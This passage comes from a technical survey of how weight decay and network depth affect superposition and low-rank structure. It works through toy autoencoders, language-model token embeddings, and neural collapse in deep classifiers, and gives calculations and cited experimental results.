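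| Penalty λ | Squared length w² | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.0267 or more | 0 | 0 |

Sharing a dimension hardly changes the cutoff. If two such features point in opposite directions along one dimension, a similar calculation gives a cutoff of about 0.026 for the pair. The pair's cutoff is slightly lower only because the two features interfere on the one input in ten thousand that activates both.

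The penalty therefore removes the rarest features first. Suppose there are 1,000 features, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and one is active on average. With λ = 0.01, only the 35 most common exceed the cutoff. In a layer of width 100, W would then have a rank of just 35, but only because the model has dropped features that it had room for. A layer of width 20 would have the same 35 candidates, although interference might remove a few more.

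The two research programmes conflict here. The penalty that produces low rank in linear networks also makes this model store fewer features, and if the penalty is strong enough, the model stores fewer features than it has dimensions.

### A sweep from strong to weak superposition

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition in the toy experiments behind their 1/m law for loss. They trained autoencoders on 1,000 features, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2 and one feature active on average. The i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. They varied α from 0 to 2, the width from 10 to 100, and the weight decay from −1 to 1. After training, the lengths of the feature directions clustered near 0 and near 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its length was above 1/2.

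Models trained with negative weight decay represented nearly all 1,000 features, while those trained with large positive decay represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, which is about a tenfold difference at width 100. The pattern was similar across the frequency distributions tested, and the strongest decay sometimes left fewer features than dimensions.

The two regimes lose accuracy for different reasons. Under weak superposition, the loss is close to 4/3 times the combined frequency of the features that the model drops. If frequencies are proportional to 1/i and a model of width 100 keeps the 100 most common features, the dropped features account for 31% of all activity and leave a loss of about 0.41, compared with 1.33 for a model that always outputs zero. Widening the layer reduces the loss only by letting the model keep more features, and each added feature is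 rarer than those already kept.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between features instead, which produces the 1/m law. Liu and colleagues tested the law with 10,240 features and three differently shaped frequency distributions, and found exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. The loss falls faster when frequencies are very uneven, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1) once α exceeds 1.5. At equal width, models with more superposition had lower loss. So in this setting, weight decay that removes superposition makes the model worse at its task.

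The sweep doesn't test the penalty derived above, because it updates the weights by a different rule. Negative decay pulls every feature direction towards length 1, lengthening the short ones and shortening the long ones, rather than simply making weights grow. The training rule therefore partly builds in the near-complete representation of features under negative decay, but not the arrangement of their directions. The ten evenly spaced decay strengths also skip zero, so every model in the sweep was trained with either positive or negative decay.

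When weight decay is positive, the calculation and the experiments differ because of the optimiser. Liu and colleagues used a version of AdamW, which rescales the gradient as Adam does and then shrinks the weights in a separate step. The strength of the decay relative to the gradient therefore differs from what a penalty in the loss would give. With feature frequencies proportional to 1/i and a decay of 0.5, the cutoff of λ/4 would leave only the most common feature, but the trained models kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions. The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

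### Correlated features cost less

In these toy models features occur independently, so interference carries no useful information. Because words in real text are correlated, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on *bag-of-words* data, which record which words a passage contains but not their order. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as prepositions. Each sample joins 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that appears in them and a 0 for every other word. The features are known, as in the toy models, but their correlations come from real text.

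Correlation between features can let a model store them with a smaller weight decay penalty. Suppose two features always have the same value. The model can represent both with the same vector, of squared length 1/2. Each output then gets half of its value from its own feature and half as interference from the other, so the sum is exactly right. The total squared length is 1, compared with 2 for two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

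The general version is *principal component analysis*, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The best linear autoencoder of width m makes WᵀW the projection onto the m leading directions. If the data vary along no more than m directions, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the amount missing from the feature's own signal. Real data meet this condition only approximately, and the part outside the m directions remains as error.

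The trace of a projection is its rank, so here the penalty ‖W‖² equals m, the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues compare this with a penalty of about d for storing every feature at length 1 and removing interference with the ReLU. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the penalty is 200 for the projection and about 10,000 for the alternative. The average squared length of a word's direction in the projection is only 0.02. When features are strongly correlated, weight decay can favour low rank without making the model drop features.

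These penalties are for two ideal solutions, which do not reconstruct the data equally well. The projection loses whatever lies outside the leading directions, and a model that relies on the ReLU can reduce its penalty by dropping rare words. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each solution is favoured.

#### Tight layers and circles

The first experiment used 12 artificial features with circular correlations, so each feature tended to occur with its neighbours on the circle. At widths below 6, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circle as a linear autoencoder. At widths from 6 to 10, it placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. At width 12, each feature had its own dimension and the circle was gone.

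The months of the year behave similarly in the Wikipedia data. January appears more often with February and December than with August. Principal component analysis places the twelve months in a circle, both in the raw data and in the directions that an autoencoder of width 1,000 learns for them. The directions of seasonal words line up with those of the matching months, so "December" adds to the output for "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel.

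Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on such inputs to add numbers modulo 113 and to give the direction from one American city to another. The networks arranged the numbers in circles and the cities in a map. In the city network, a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The features in this network are the two coordinates, stored in two dimensions without superposition. This offers a way to settle the earlier ambiguity about rings in language models. If the items on a ring tend to occur together in the pattern that the ring shows, superposition of correlated features is the likelier explanation.

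#### Which words need the ReLU

The months are in linear superposition, since a linear decoder recovers them with an R² of 0.98 and none of their directions are perpendicular. Most words are not in linear superposition. In a model of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and a nonlinear decoder recovered another 4,073 that the linear one did not.

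Together these are 5.7 words per dimension, which is strong superposition by this lenient standard. But the 522 linearly readable words are fewer than the 800 dimensions, so the layer holds more features than dimensions only because of the words that need the ReLU. Linear superposition makes storage more efficient here, but it does not by itself explain how the layer holds so many features.

Both mechanisms can also apply to the same word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members reach an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages but almost zero when each word is the only one in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. Related words raise the output for "Beatles", and a negative bias followed by the ReLU keeps that output at zero when those words appear without it. The model partly reconstructs "Beatles" from its context, so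 a good R² does not always mean the model has stored the word separately.

#### The effect of decay on the clusters

At width 200, the learned directions form clusters of related words, such as sports, verbs and proper names. Without weight decay, the clusters weaken as the width grows to 800, but they return when the model trains with weight decay. In a longer comparison between no decay and a decay of 4, the clusters persist over a wider range of widths with decay. This matches the prediction from the weight norms, because both a narrow layer and a penalty on weights favour shared directions.

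The evidence for the effect of weight decay consists of pictures made with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional vectors onto a page while trying to keep neighbours together. Clusters do not show that a model has kept its features, because even words with an R² below 0.3 cluster by meaning. The model places these words among the words they occur with before it can reconstruct them. The conflict depends on how the number of recoverable words changes with decay, which Prieto and colleagues do not report.

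The amount of correlation also matters. When each sample covers more text, fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout can reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. A network trained on long passages may therefore have more opportunity to keep its weights small in this way than one trained on short passages.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also describes tighter packing under weight decay, but in the weights of small networks trained on several tasks at once. It reports that their solutions needed about 4.3 principal components with a decay of 0.5 or more and about 6.3 with a decay of 0.3. These components are directions in weight space shared by solutions to different tasks, so the counts don't directly measure how features share directions in a layer's activations.

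### Why language models can keep rare features

The main objection to applying the toy result to language models is that they usually train with weight decay, yet their token vectors are in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition but say they did not study why language models have so much of it. Language model training differs from the toy calculation in at least three ways: it applies the decay separately from the gradient, uses layers that cancel the scale of the weights, and sometimes exempts the token vectors from decay. Researchers have tested parts of each of these possible explanations, but none of these tests measured the number of recoverable features with and without decay.

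#### Decay outside the loss

*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) analyses AdamW when every step uses the full dataset. It proves that if the weights converge, under mild conditions on the settings, they satisfy the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss while keeping every individual weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This differs from minimising the loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

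For the single feature, this removes the cutoff. With λ = 0.1 the weight may be anywhere between −10 and 10. The best value of w is 1 for any a above zero, since nothing inside those limits costs anything. A feature of length 1 in a wide layer is even further from the limits, because its individual weights are much smaller than 1. (The point w = 0 also satisfies the first-order conditions, but the slightest push away from it grows.)

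Yet Liu and colleagues trained toy models with AdamW, and the models did drop features at decay strengths well below 1. The training used random batches, which the theorem excludes, and the noise from these batches is a plausible reason for the difference. In an autoencoder, a rare feature's direction also receives gradients when other features interfere with its output. Adam divides its updates by the typical size of all these gradients, which can leave the useful part of each update too small to withstand the decay.

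The input vectors of language models are a cleaner case, because a token's input vector receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found 251 input vectors with lengths below a millionth in OLMoE, an open language model whose training text is public. Nearly all of them had lengths of about 3 × 10⁻¹², and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens. Weight decay alone would produce about this length, since it multiplies an unused vector by roughly e⁻²⁶ over the whole training run.

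Every token that occurred in the sample had a vector of length 0.11 to 0.60. A token with a frequency of one in 364 million would occur about 14,000 times in the full training run of roughly a million steps, so even a gradient on about one step in a hundred seems to be enough to keep a vector at ordinary length. This agrees with the rescaling in Adam, which enlarges gradients that are usually zero, and is very unlike a cutoff that removes all features below a moderate frequency. However, the measurement covers only length, and a vector of ordinary length may still be hard to distinguish from others.

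Weight decay can make a model less confident about rare tokens while it still predicts nearly all of them correctly. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW and a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens. In one set of runs, raising the decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. When they weighted every token in the vocabulary equally, so that rare tokens counted as much as common ones, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163, but accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%.

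The experiment also applied little total decay. Its learning rate started at 0.00005 and fell smoothly over 10,000 steps, so even a weight decay of 1 would shrink an unused weight by only about 22%. In OLMoE, the total shrinkage was a factor of several hundred billion. The film-review results therefore show which tokens are harmed first, but not what the effect would be by the end of a long training run.

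Pinto and colleagues also cite a theorem that does give a frequency cutoff. It treats next-token prediction as classification into K classes and lets the model choose a free activation vector, with no negative entries, for every one of N training examples. With penalties of strength λ_W on the classifier and λ_H on the activations, the best solution ignores a token that is the correct answer at most

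λ_W λ_H N² (K − 1)/K

times. The theorem requires the width to be at least K, so every class can have its own dimension. It confirms that a penalty on squared size can drop rare classes even when there is plenty of room, but it leaves out superposition, and its penalty is not the decay in AdamW.

#### Layers that cancel scale

Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) points out that this can make a network's function independent of the scale of its weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights without restricting what the network can compute, but it makes each gradient step larger relative to the weights. The ratio of step size to weight norm is called the *effective learning rate*. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that for image classifiers with normalisation in every layer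 but the last, this ratio explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new data.

In the one-feature model, a normalisation layer after the encoder would remove the cutoff. The activation would have the same size for any nonzero w, so decay could shrink w without loss of accuracy. With several active features, normalisation cancels only the scaling shared by all their directions, so a feature whose direction is shorter than the others still contributes less to the activation vector. Normalisation layers also add a small constant before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero, and the unused vectors in OLMoE are so short that this constant dominates the divisor.

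Transformers are not fully independent of weight scale, because the residual stream bypasses the normalisation inside each block. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much this matters. They trained one language model using AdamW with a decay of 0.1 and another with no decay, adjusting the second model's learning rate at every step to match the first's effective learning rate. Over training, the two losses differed by 0.0048 on average. In one of their standard configurations, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data produced larger differences, of 0.011 and 0.016.

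This is the strongest direct test of any of the three explanations. Almost all of weight decay's effect on the loss could be reproduced without it, so the penalty on weight size seems to matter little for overall performance. The two models may still have had different features, though. Many features in superposition should be rare, and the film-review experiment illustrates that predictions of rare tokens can get worse while the average loss stays almost constant.

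#### Exempt token vectors

Some developers do not apply decay to the token vectors. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a decay of 0.1 made an earlier model's input token vectors very small, which enlarged the gradients in early layers and caused more spikes during training. After the developers turned off decay for these vectors, their lengths stabilised. *OLMoE* (2024) compared training with and without this decay and found that performance was slightly better with it, so its developers kept it. Neither comparison measured superposition.

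Exempting token vectors from weight decay would stop decay from shrinking them, and tokens are the features with the best evidence for superposition. The exemption cannot explain how other features survive, because attention and MLP layers write those features into the residual stream with matrices that are still subject to decay. It is not necessary for tokens either, since OLMoE applies decay to its token vectors and still keeps the ones it uses.

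#### A gradient for every output vector

Liu and colleagues suggest the softmax function as another possible cause. It gives every token a positive probability, so each step pushes a wrong token's output vector slightly away from the current activation. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, a feature of length zero receives no gradient and stays at zero. Many language models keep separate input and output vectors for each token, so the two can be compared. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that, of 979 tokens whose input vectors had almost vanished, 92% had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the typical one in their model. None of the 101 models that use the same vectors for input and output had any vanished tokens.

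The softmax therefore protects output vectors from decay. But it always pushes the output vector of a token that never occurs away from the activations that the model produces for other tokens. All such tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their output vectors should end up almost parallel once decay has erased their random starting values. They would then be long but impossible to tell apart. A language model can therefore have fewer recoverable tokens than rows in its output matrix, even if every row stays long.

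## Deep classifiers: when low-rank pressure makes classes share dimensions

Unlike in the tied autoencoder, weight decay can favour packing features into fewer dimensions when a network multiplies more than two matrices together. This low-rank bias can make features overlap without removing any of them. The best-studied examples are classifiers, where the features are the classes.

### Neural collapse and free features

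*Neural collapse* is a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 in image classifiers trained well past the point where they fit all their training examples. In the layer before the output, all examples of a class end up at almost the same point. The K class points are equally far from their common centre and as far apart from each other as possible, so the directions from the centre to any two of them have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). They form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four, and which occupies K − 1 dimensions. The output weights for each class align with the direction from the centre to its class point. In networks without biases that train on squared error, the class points lie in perpendicular directions instead and occupy K dimensions. In both cases there is about one dimension per class, so classes hardly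 share dimensions.

Theorists use the *unconstrained features model* to explain neural collapse. It replaces most of the network with one freely adjustable feature vector for each training example, and training optimises these vectors along with the last layer's weights. The justification is that a large enough network could map its training examples to almost any set of points. The deep version keeps the last L weight matrices, so the class scores are W_L ⋯ W₂W₁H, where the columns of H are the free features. Some versions apply a ReLU between the layers. The model leaves out the content of the data. It also applies weight decay directly to the features, whereas practical training applies it only to the weights.

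### Why depth rewards sharing

Let Z be the K × K matrix whose columns are the scores for an example of each class. Without ReLUs, Z is the product of L + 1 matrices, namely the L weight matrices and H. By the earlier result on the Schatten quasi-norm, the smallest possible average of their squared norms is

σ₁^q + σ₂^q + …, with q = 2/(L + 1),

where the σ's are the singular values of Z.

Suppose Z is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues, and every class gets a score of 1 on its own examples. The eigenvalues then add up to K, the trace of Z. If r of them are equal and the rest are zero, each is K/r, and the sum of their q-th powers is

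r × (K/r)^q = r^(1−q) K^q.

With one layer, q is 1 and the sum is K at every rank, as in the tied autoencoder. With more layers, q is below 1 and the sum falls as the rank falls. For K = 16 and L = 3, q is 1/2 and the sum is 4√r, so it is 16 at rank 16, 8 at rank 4 and 4 at rank 1.

This calculation leaves out whether the network can still tell the classes apart. At rank 1, the sixteen class points are at 1 or −1 on a line, so at least eight coincide. A classifier needs *margins*, meaning that the score of the correct class has to exceed every other score by some amount. In fewer dimensions the class points are closer together, so they have to be farther from the origin to keep the same margin, and this raises the penalty again.

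The next table accounts for this and compares four arrangements of 16 classes, each scaled so that its smallest margin is 1. The opposite pairs lie on eight perpendicular axes, and the cube arrangement has one class at each of the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube.

| Arrangement | Rank | Penalty, L = 1 | Penalty, L = 3 | Penalty, L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
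| Opposite pairs | 8 | 16 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Cube | 4 | 32 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Circle | 2 | 210 | 20.5 | 6.4 |

With one layer, neural collapse has the lowest penalty. With three layers, the pairs and the cube have the same penalty, which is lower than that of collapse. With seven layers, the circle has the lowest penalty, although its points need a squared length of 13.1, compared with 0.94 for collapse. Greater depth therefore favours lower rank, but margins limit how low the rank can usefully go at a given depth.

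### Ten classes in five dimensions

In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved a similar result for ReLU networks. They used the deep unconstrained features model with squared error and weight decay on every matrix, and constructed a solution with a lower regularized loss than neural collapse.

For ten classes, the construction uses the ten pairs that can be formed from the numbers 1 to 5. Each class gets one pair, and each number gets one dimension. The point for class {1, 2} is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), up to a positive scale factor. Two classes that share a number have a cosine of 1/2, and two that share none are perpendicular. Because all values are nonnegative, the ReLUs in the middle layers don't change them, and these layers can keep the same five dimensions.

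Five dimensions are not enough for the output, because no linear readout can turn a rank-5 matrix into ten independent scores. The last hidden layer solves this with ten neurons, one for each pair. A neuron gives weight −1 to the two numbers in its own pair and +1 to the other three. Its value for a class is the sum of the weights for that class's two numbers:

| Numbers that the class shares with the neuron's pair | Classes | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
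|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU doubles the rank by changing only one value per neuron, from −2 to 0. In the 10 × 10 matrix of neurons and classes, this adds 2 to every diagonal entry and therefore to every eigenvalue. Before the ReLU, the eigenvalues are 4 (once), 0 (five times) and −6 (four times), so the rank is 5. Afterwards they are 6, 2 and −4, so the rank is 10 and a linear output layer can recover every class. The ReLU serves the same purpose in the small codes that store two features in one dimension or three in a plane.

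r numbers form r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so K classes need only about √(2K) dimensions before the last ReLU. For example, 45 dimensions are enough for 990 classes.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that this construction has a lower loss than neural collapse if there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, and every layer is at least as wide as the number of classes. As K grows, the ratio of the two losses is at most of order

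K^(−(L−3)/(2L+2)),

provided that the loss under collapse stays below 0.499. (A network with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.5.) With seven layers, this bound halves for every sixteenfold increase in the number of classes. With three layers the exponent is zero, so the bound shows no growing advantage, although their numerical comparisons found a large gap for many classes even there.

Their formulas also show how much the construction lowers the penalty on all the matrices except the last, when the combined loss from errors and last-layer weights is held fixed. With four layers, the reduction is at least 12% for ten classes and more than half for 990 classes.

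The low-rank bias changes how the classes are arranged but does not mix examples of different classes. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, in the same model, every optimal solution still maps all examples of a class to a single point in the last hidden layer. This part of neural collapse is compatible with low rank because variation within classes would only add directions.

They then tested whether gradient descent finds such solutions. In the image experiments, they attached a *head* of several fully connected layers to a ResNet-20, a standard image network, and measured the rank of the class averages in the head's hidden layers. Both datasets have ten classes (MNIST's are handwritten digits), so neural collapse would give a rank of 10.

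| Experiment | Rank |
|---|---|
| Free features, four layers | 5 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay on the head and its input features | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary weight decay, third layer of the head | 8 to 9 |
| MNIST, ordinary weight decay, third layer of the head | 5 to 7 |

Some of the trained networks, including one trained on MNIST with ordinary weight decay, learned exactly the graph arrangement. But the experiments with ordinary decay used large decay values, and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell below 10 only when the decay was high.

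For 6 and 15 classes, gradient descent found solutions that resemble the graph arrangement but are slightly better. With 15 classes and seven layers, the early layers had rank 3, half the rank of the graph arrangement.

### Depth without weight decay

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth is enough to make classes share dimensions, even without weight decay. They studied the deep unconstrained features model with linear layers and *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class.

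Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can settle. Lyu and Li proved that, once the loss is low enough, this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the total squared norm of all the matrices while keeping every margin at 1 or more. The table for 16 classes compares four candidate solutions to this minimization problem, so the penalties it lists matter even without weight decay.

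Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution for two layers and at least six classes, or for three or more layers and at least four classes. The proof compares it with opposite pairs. For an even number of classes, the pairs win when

(K/2) × 2^q < K − 1.

For six classes and two layers, the left side is 4.76 and the right side is 5. But neural collapse is still a local optimum, so training can end there.

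This is because multiplying low-rank matrices together shrinks the norm less. If a matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each singular value is 1/√r. Multiplying L + 1 such matrices with their directions aligned gives a product with a norm of r^(−L/2). With ten classes and four layers (L = 4), neural collapse has rank 9 and the product's norm is 1/81. At rank 2 the norm is 1/4, about 20 times as large.

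Most of this advantage disappears once we include margins. If the ten classes are evenly spaced on a circle, the smallest margin is 2.7% of the norm of Z, compared with 33% under collapse, so the circle's margin is only 1.6 times that under collapse. Five opposite pairs lose less separation, so their margin is 2.2 times that under collapse. Garrod and colleagues describe the low-rank solutions as trading discrimination for confidence, meaning that the scores are larger but the classes are less well separated relative to the size of the scores.

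As the number of layers goes to infinity, the penalty approaches the rank, so the lowest rank that separates the classes has the smallest penalty. Rank 1 can separate only two classes, because all columns of scores would be multiples of one vector and the highest score would always belong to the class with that vector's largest or smallest entry. Rank 2 is enough for any number of classes, for the same reason that GPT-2's token vectors could all lie in a plane. Garrod and colleagues proved that the best rank-2 arrangement is a regular polygon with K corners, assuming that all examples of a class coincide, that the class points have equal lengths, and that Z is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

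In their ten-layer experiments, every run that ended at rank 2 produced such a polygon. They applied a small weight decay early in these runs to help them converge, then switched it off. They used no weight decay in their image experiments, where they trained a ResNet-20 with a ReLU head of width 50 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the head from one to eight layers. With one layer, the effective rank of the average class scores was about 9, as in neural collapse. It fell as they added layers, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

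### Softmax codes

A classifier also arranges its classes in a regular polygon if its last hidden layer has only two dimensions. Neural collapse with K classes needs K − 1 dimensions, so a narrower layer requires another arrangement. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) calls this arrangement a *softmax code*: K points of length 1 in m dimensions, placed to maximise the smallest distance between any point and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them).

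The convex hull matters because a linear classifier chooses the class with the highest score. If the output weights of one class lie inside the convex hull of the others, its score is a weighted average of the other classes' scores for every input, so it can never be the highest. The further its weights lie outside the hull, the larger the margin can be. In a regular polygon with corners at distance 1 from the centre, each corner lies 1 − cos(2π/K) from the hull of the others, which is 0.19 for ten classes and 0.002 for a hundred. If K is at most m + 1, the softmax code is the simplex of neural collapse.

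Jiang and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with only ten dimensions in its last hidden layer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They fixed the lengths of the features and output weights at 1 and divided the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. At low temperatures, the output weights approached a softmax code and the features of each class gathered around their class point. Test accuracy was also highest at low temperatures.

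Some points in a softmax code are closer together than others, unlike in a simplex, so it matters which class gets which point. The trained networks placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together than dissimilar ones, such as cats and trucks. Forcing a different assignment made the networks worse. So the overlaps carry information about the data, somewhat like the overlaps between the months in the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text.

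In that experiment, a narrow layer forces the classes to share dimensions. Depth seems to have the same effect even in wide layers. Garrod and colleagues compared four-layer networks wide enough for neural collapse with one-layer networks of width r. When a four-layer network ended at rank r, its margins, relative to the size of the scores, closely matched those of the one-layer network. This suggests that deep networks learn softmax codes for fewer dimensions than they have, but the proof covers only infinite depth.

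### Why neural collapse is still common

If low-rank solutions are better, it is surprising that researchers keep finding neural collapse. The explanations concern where training starts and which solutions it can reach.

#### Small weight decay

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied the linear model with cross-entropy and weight decay. Collapse is again suboptimal for the same numbers of layers and classes as without weight decay. But they proved that if the decay is small enough, some collapse solutions are critical points where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent can therefore settle at these points even though better solutions exist. The advantage of those better solutions also shrinks as the decay gets smaller, because any arrangement that separates the classes can then reach a loss close to zero.

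Strong weight decay leads to much lower ranks. Garrod and Keating trained image classifiers with a three-layer linear head and weight decay on the head and its input features. Only four singular values were above 0.000001 on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, compared with the nine that neural collapse would give.

#### Large width

In experiments with free features, Súkeník and colleagues found that wider layers made neural collapse more likely. Wider networks therefore tended to miss the better low-rank solutions and end with a higher loss. Garrod and colleagues found the same effect on rank in image classifiers with three-layer ReLU heads, where increasing the width from 50 to 200 generally raised the effective rank on both datasets.

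One possible explanation is that more weight settings produce neural collapse than produce a low-rank solution. Garrod and Keating calculated the dimension of the set of weight settings that give each solution's scores. As the width grows, the ratio of the dimension for collapse to the dimension for a rank-r solution rises towards (K − 1)/r, which is 9/5 for ten classes in opposite pairs. A larger set might be easier for gradient descent to find, but this is a heuristic argument, and training still reached low-rank solutions in some cases where the ratio was above 1.

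The early dynamics of training explain this more directly. A modified form of the growth equation for linear networks applies here too, and it favours low rank by amplifying small differences between singular values. But Garrod and colleagues proved that the scores of a wide network start to move towards a simplex, because very wide random matrices nearly preserve lengths and angles. All K − 1 singular values therefore grow at almost the same rate, which leaves little difference to amplify.

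Once the scores are large enough, neural collapse is stable. For a special initialisation that keeps the singular directions fixed, the sum of the singular values (in suitably scaled units) has to exceed

(K − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1).

The threshold is zero with one layer, and 7.5 with three layers and 16 classes. A wide network can pass it while its singular values are still nearly equal. With the same special initialisation but unequal starting values, the effective rank for 16 classes fell from 15 with one layer to about 4 in deep networks. Four is the lowest rank possible in that setting, and it is the rank of the cube in the table.

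#### Skip connections

Most modern networks have *skip connections*, which add a block's input to its output, as in the residual stream of a transformer. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that depth has the opposite effect in such networks. With normalisation layers and weight decay, the best solutions come closer to neural collapse as the number of blocks grows.

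A rough estimate shows why. Suppose L blocks together have to move the class points a distance D. Each block then has to move them only D/L, and if it has one weight matrix, that matrix's squared norm can be of order (D/L)². The total penalty on the hidden layers is then of order D²/L, which vanishes as L grows, so it no longer favours low rank. This leaves a penalty on the output weights, with features of fixed length, and neural collapse is optimal for that problem.

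Blocks used in practice usually have two weight matrices in a row. By the same count, the penalty per block is of order D/L, so the total stays of order D however many blocks there are. This is consistent with the theorem for such blocks, which requires the weight decay to go to zero as depth increases. For transformers with one matrix per MLP block, the theorem also requires a width of more than twice the vocabulary size, which excludes ordinary language models.

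This result doesn't contradict the low-rank experiments, because those measured heads without skip connections, even though the heads sat on top of a residual network. It also fits the original observations of neural collapse by Papyan and colleagues. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of the networks in which collapse was found had skip connections, and that VGG, an older design without them, showed the weakest collapse.

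Low rank may also hurt performance outside the training set. Across the 45 MNIST classifiers that Garrod and colleagues trained with different depths and widths, those with lower effective rank generally did worse on new images. The relation was loose, and some networks with high effective rank also did badly. Smaller margins are a plausible cause, but the unconstrained features model can't be used to test this because it has no new examples.

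### Whether shared classes are superposition

We can compare these classifiers with superposition by treating each class as a feature that is 1 on examples of that class and 0 on all others. In the graph arrangement for ten classes, every class point overlaps with six others, and a decoder with one ReLU layer recovers all ten classes exactly. This meets both clauses of the definition by Prieto and colleagues, so the premise that few directions carry few features is false here too.

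Whether this is superposition in the strong sense depends on which dimensions we count. The graph arrangement has two classes for every dimension it occupies, but the layers in the free-features experiment were 30 wide, so there was a third of a class per available dimension. The classes in these deep classifiers share dimensions even though most of the layer is unused, unlike the features in the toy autoencoder, which share dimensions because there are too few for each feature to have its own. Overlapping feature directions in a trained network therefore don't prove that its layers were too narrow.

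The classes in these models are also mutually exclusive. Exactly one is active on each input, which is the sparsest case in which any feature is active, so no two active classes can interfere with each other. As with the days of the week, we could equally count the class as a single feature with K possible values. On that count, low-rank bias has only compressed the way the network stores one variable.

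The low-rank arrangements rely on this exclusivity. With ten classes on a circle, the sum of the first and third class points lies in the same direction as the second. In the graph arrangement, {1, 2} and {3, 4} together give the same point as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so no decoder can tell the two combinations apart. A network that must recognise several independent features at once needs a code with more dimensions, and none of these theorems shows that depth would lead training to find such a code.

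## Low rank in each layer or task, high rank in the sum

A classifier with ten exclusive classes performs one small task, while a language model performs a great many. Training might keep the weights for each task, or each layer, close to low rank while all of them together use every available direction, which would reconcile low rank with many features.

### Counting tasks

The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. If each of T tasks needs a weight matrix of rank r, a layer that performs them all can have a rank of up to Tr. In a layer of width 1,000, 333 tasks of rank 3 can use separate directions, which takes up 999 of them. The 334th task needs three directions but only one is free, so it has to share at least two with other tasks. The layer's rank can't exceed 1,000, however many tasks the network learns.

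We can write any matrix of rank 999 as a sum of 333 matrices of rank 3, in infinitely many ways. In two dimensions, for example, the identity matrix is the sum of the projections onto any two perpendicular lines. So the fact that low-rank matrices can add up to a high-rank one explains little by itself. It helps reconcile low-rank bias with superposition only if the pieces do separate jobs, so that the network needs just a few of them on any one input.

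Tasks can share directions if they don't disturb each other too much. Suppose each task's matrix reads r random perpendicular directions and copies what it finds to r other random perpendicular directions. An input of length 1 in the first task's reading directions then produces an output of length 1 in its writing directions. Every other task also picks up a little of this input, with an average squared length of r/m. Only a share r/m of that lands in the first task's writing directions, so the interference that the task itself receives has a squared length of about

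(T − 1) r²/m².

For m = 1,000 and r = 3, and a signal of squared length 1, this gives:

| Tasks | Rank of the sum | Total interference | Interference in the task's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 999 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.09 |
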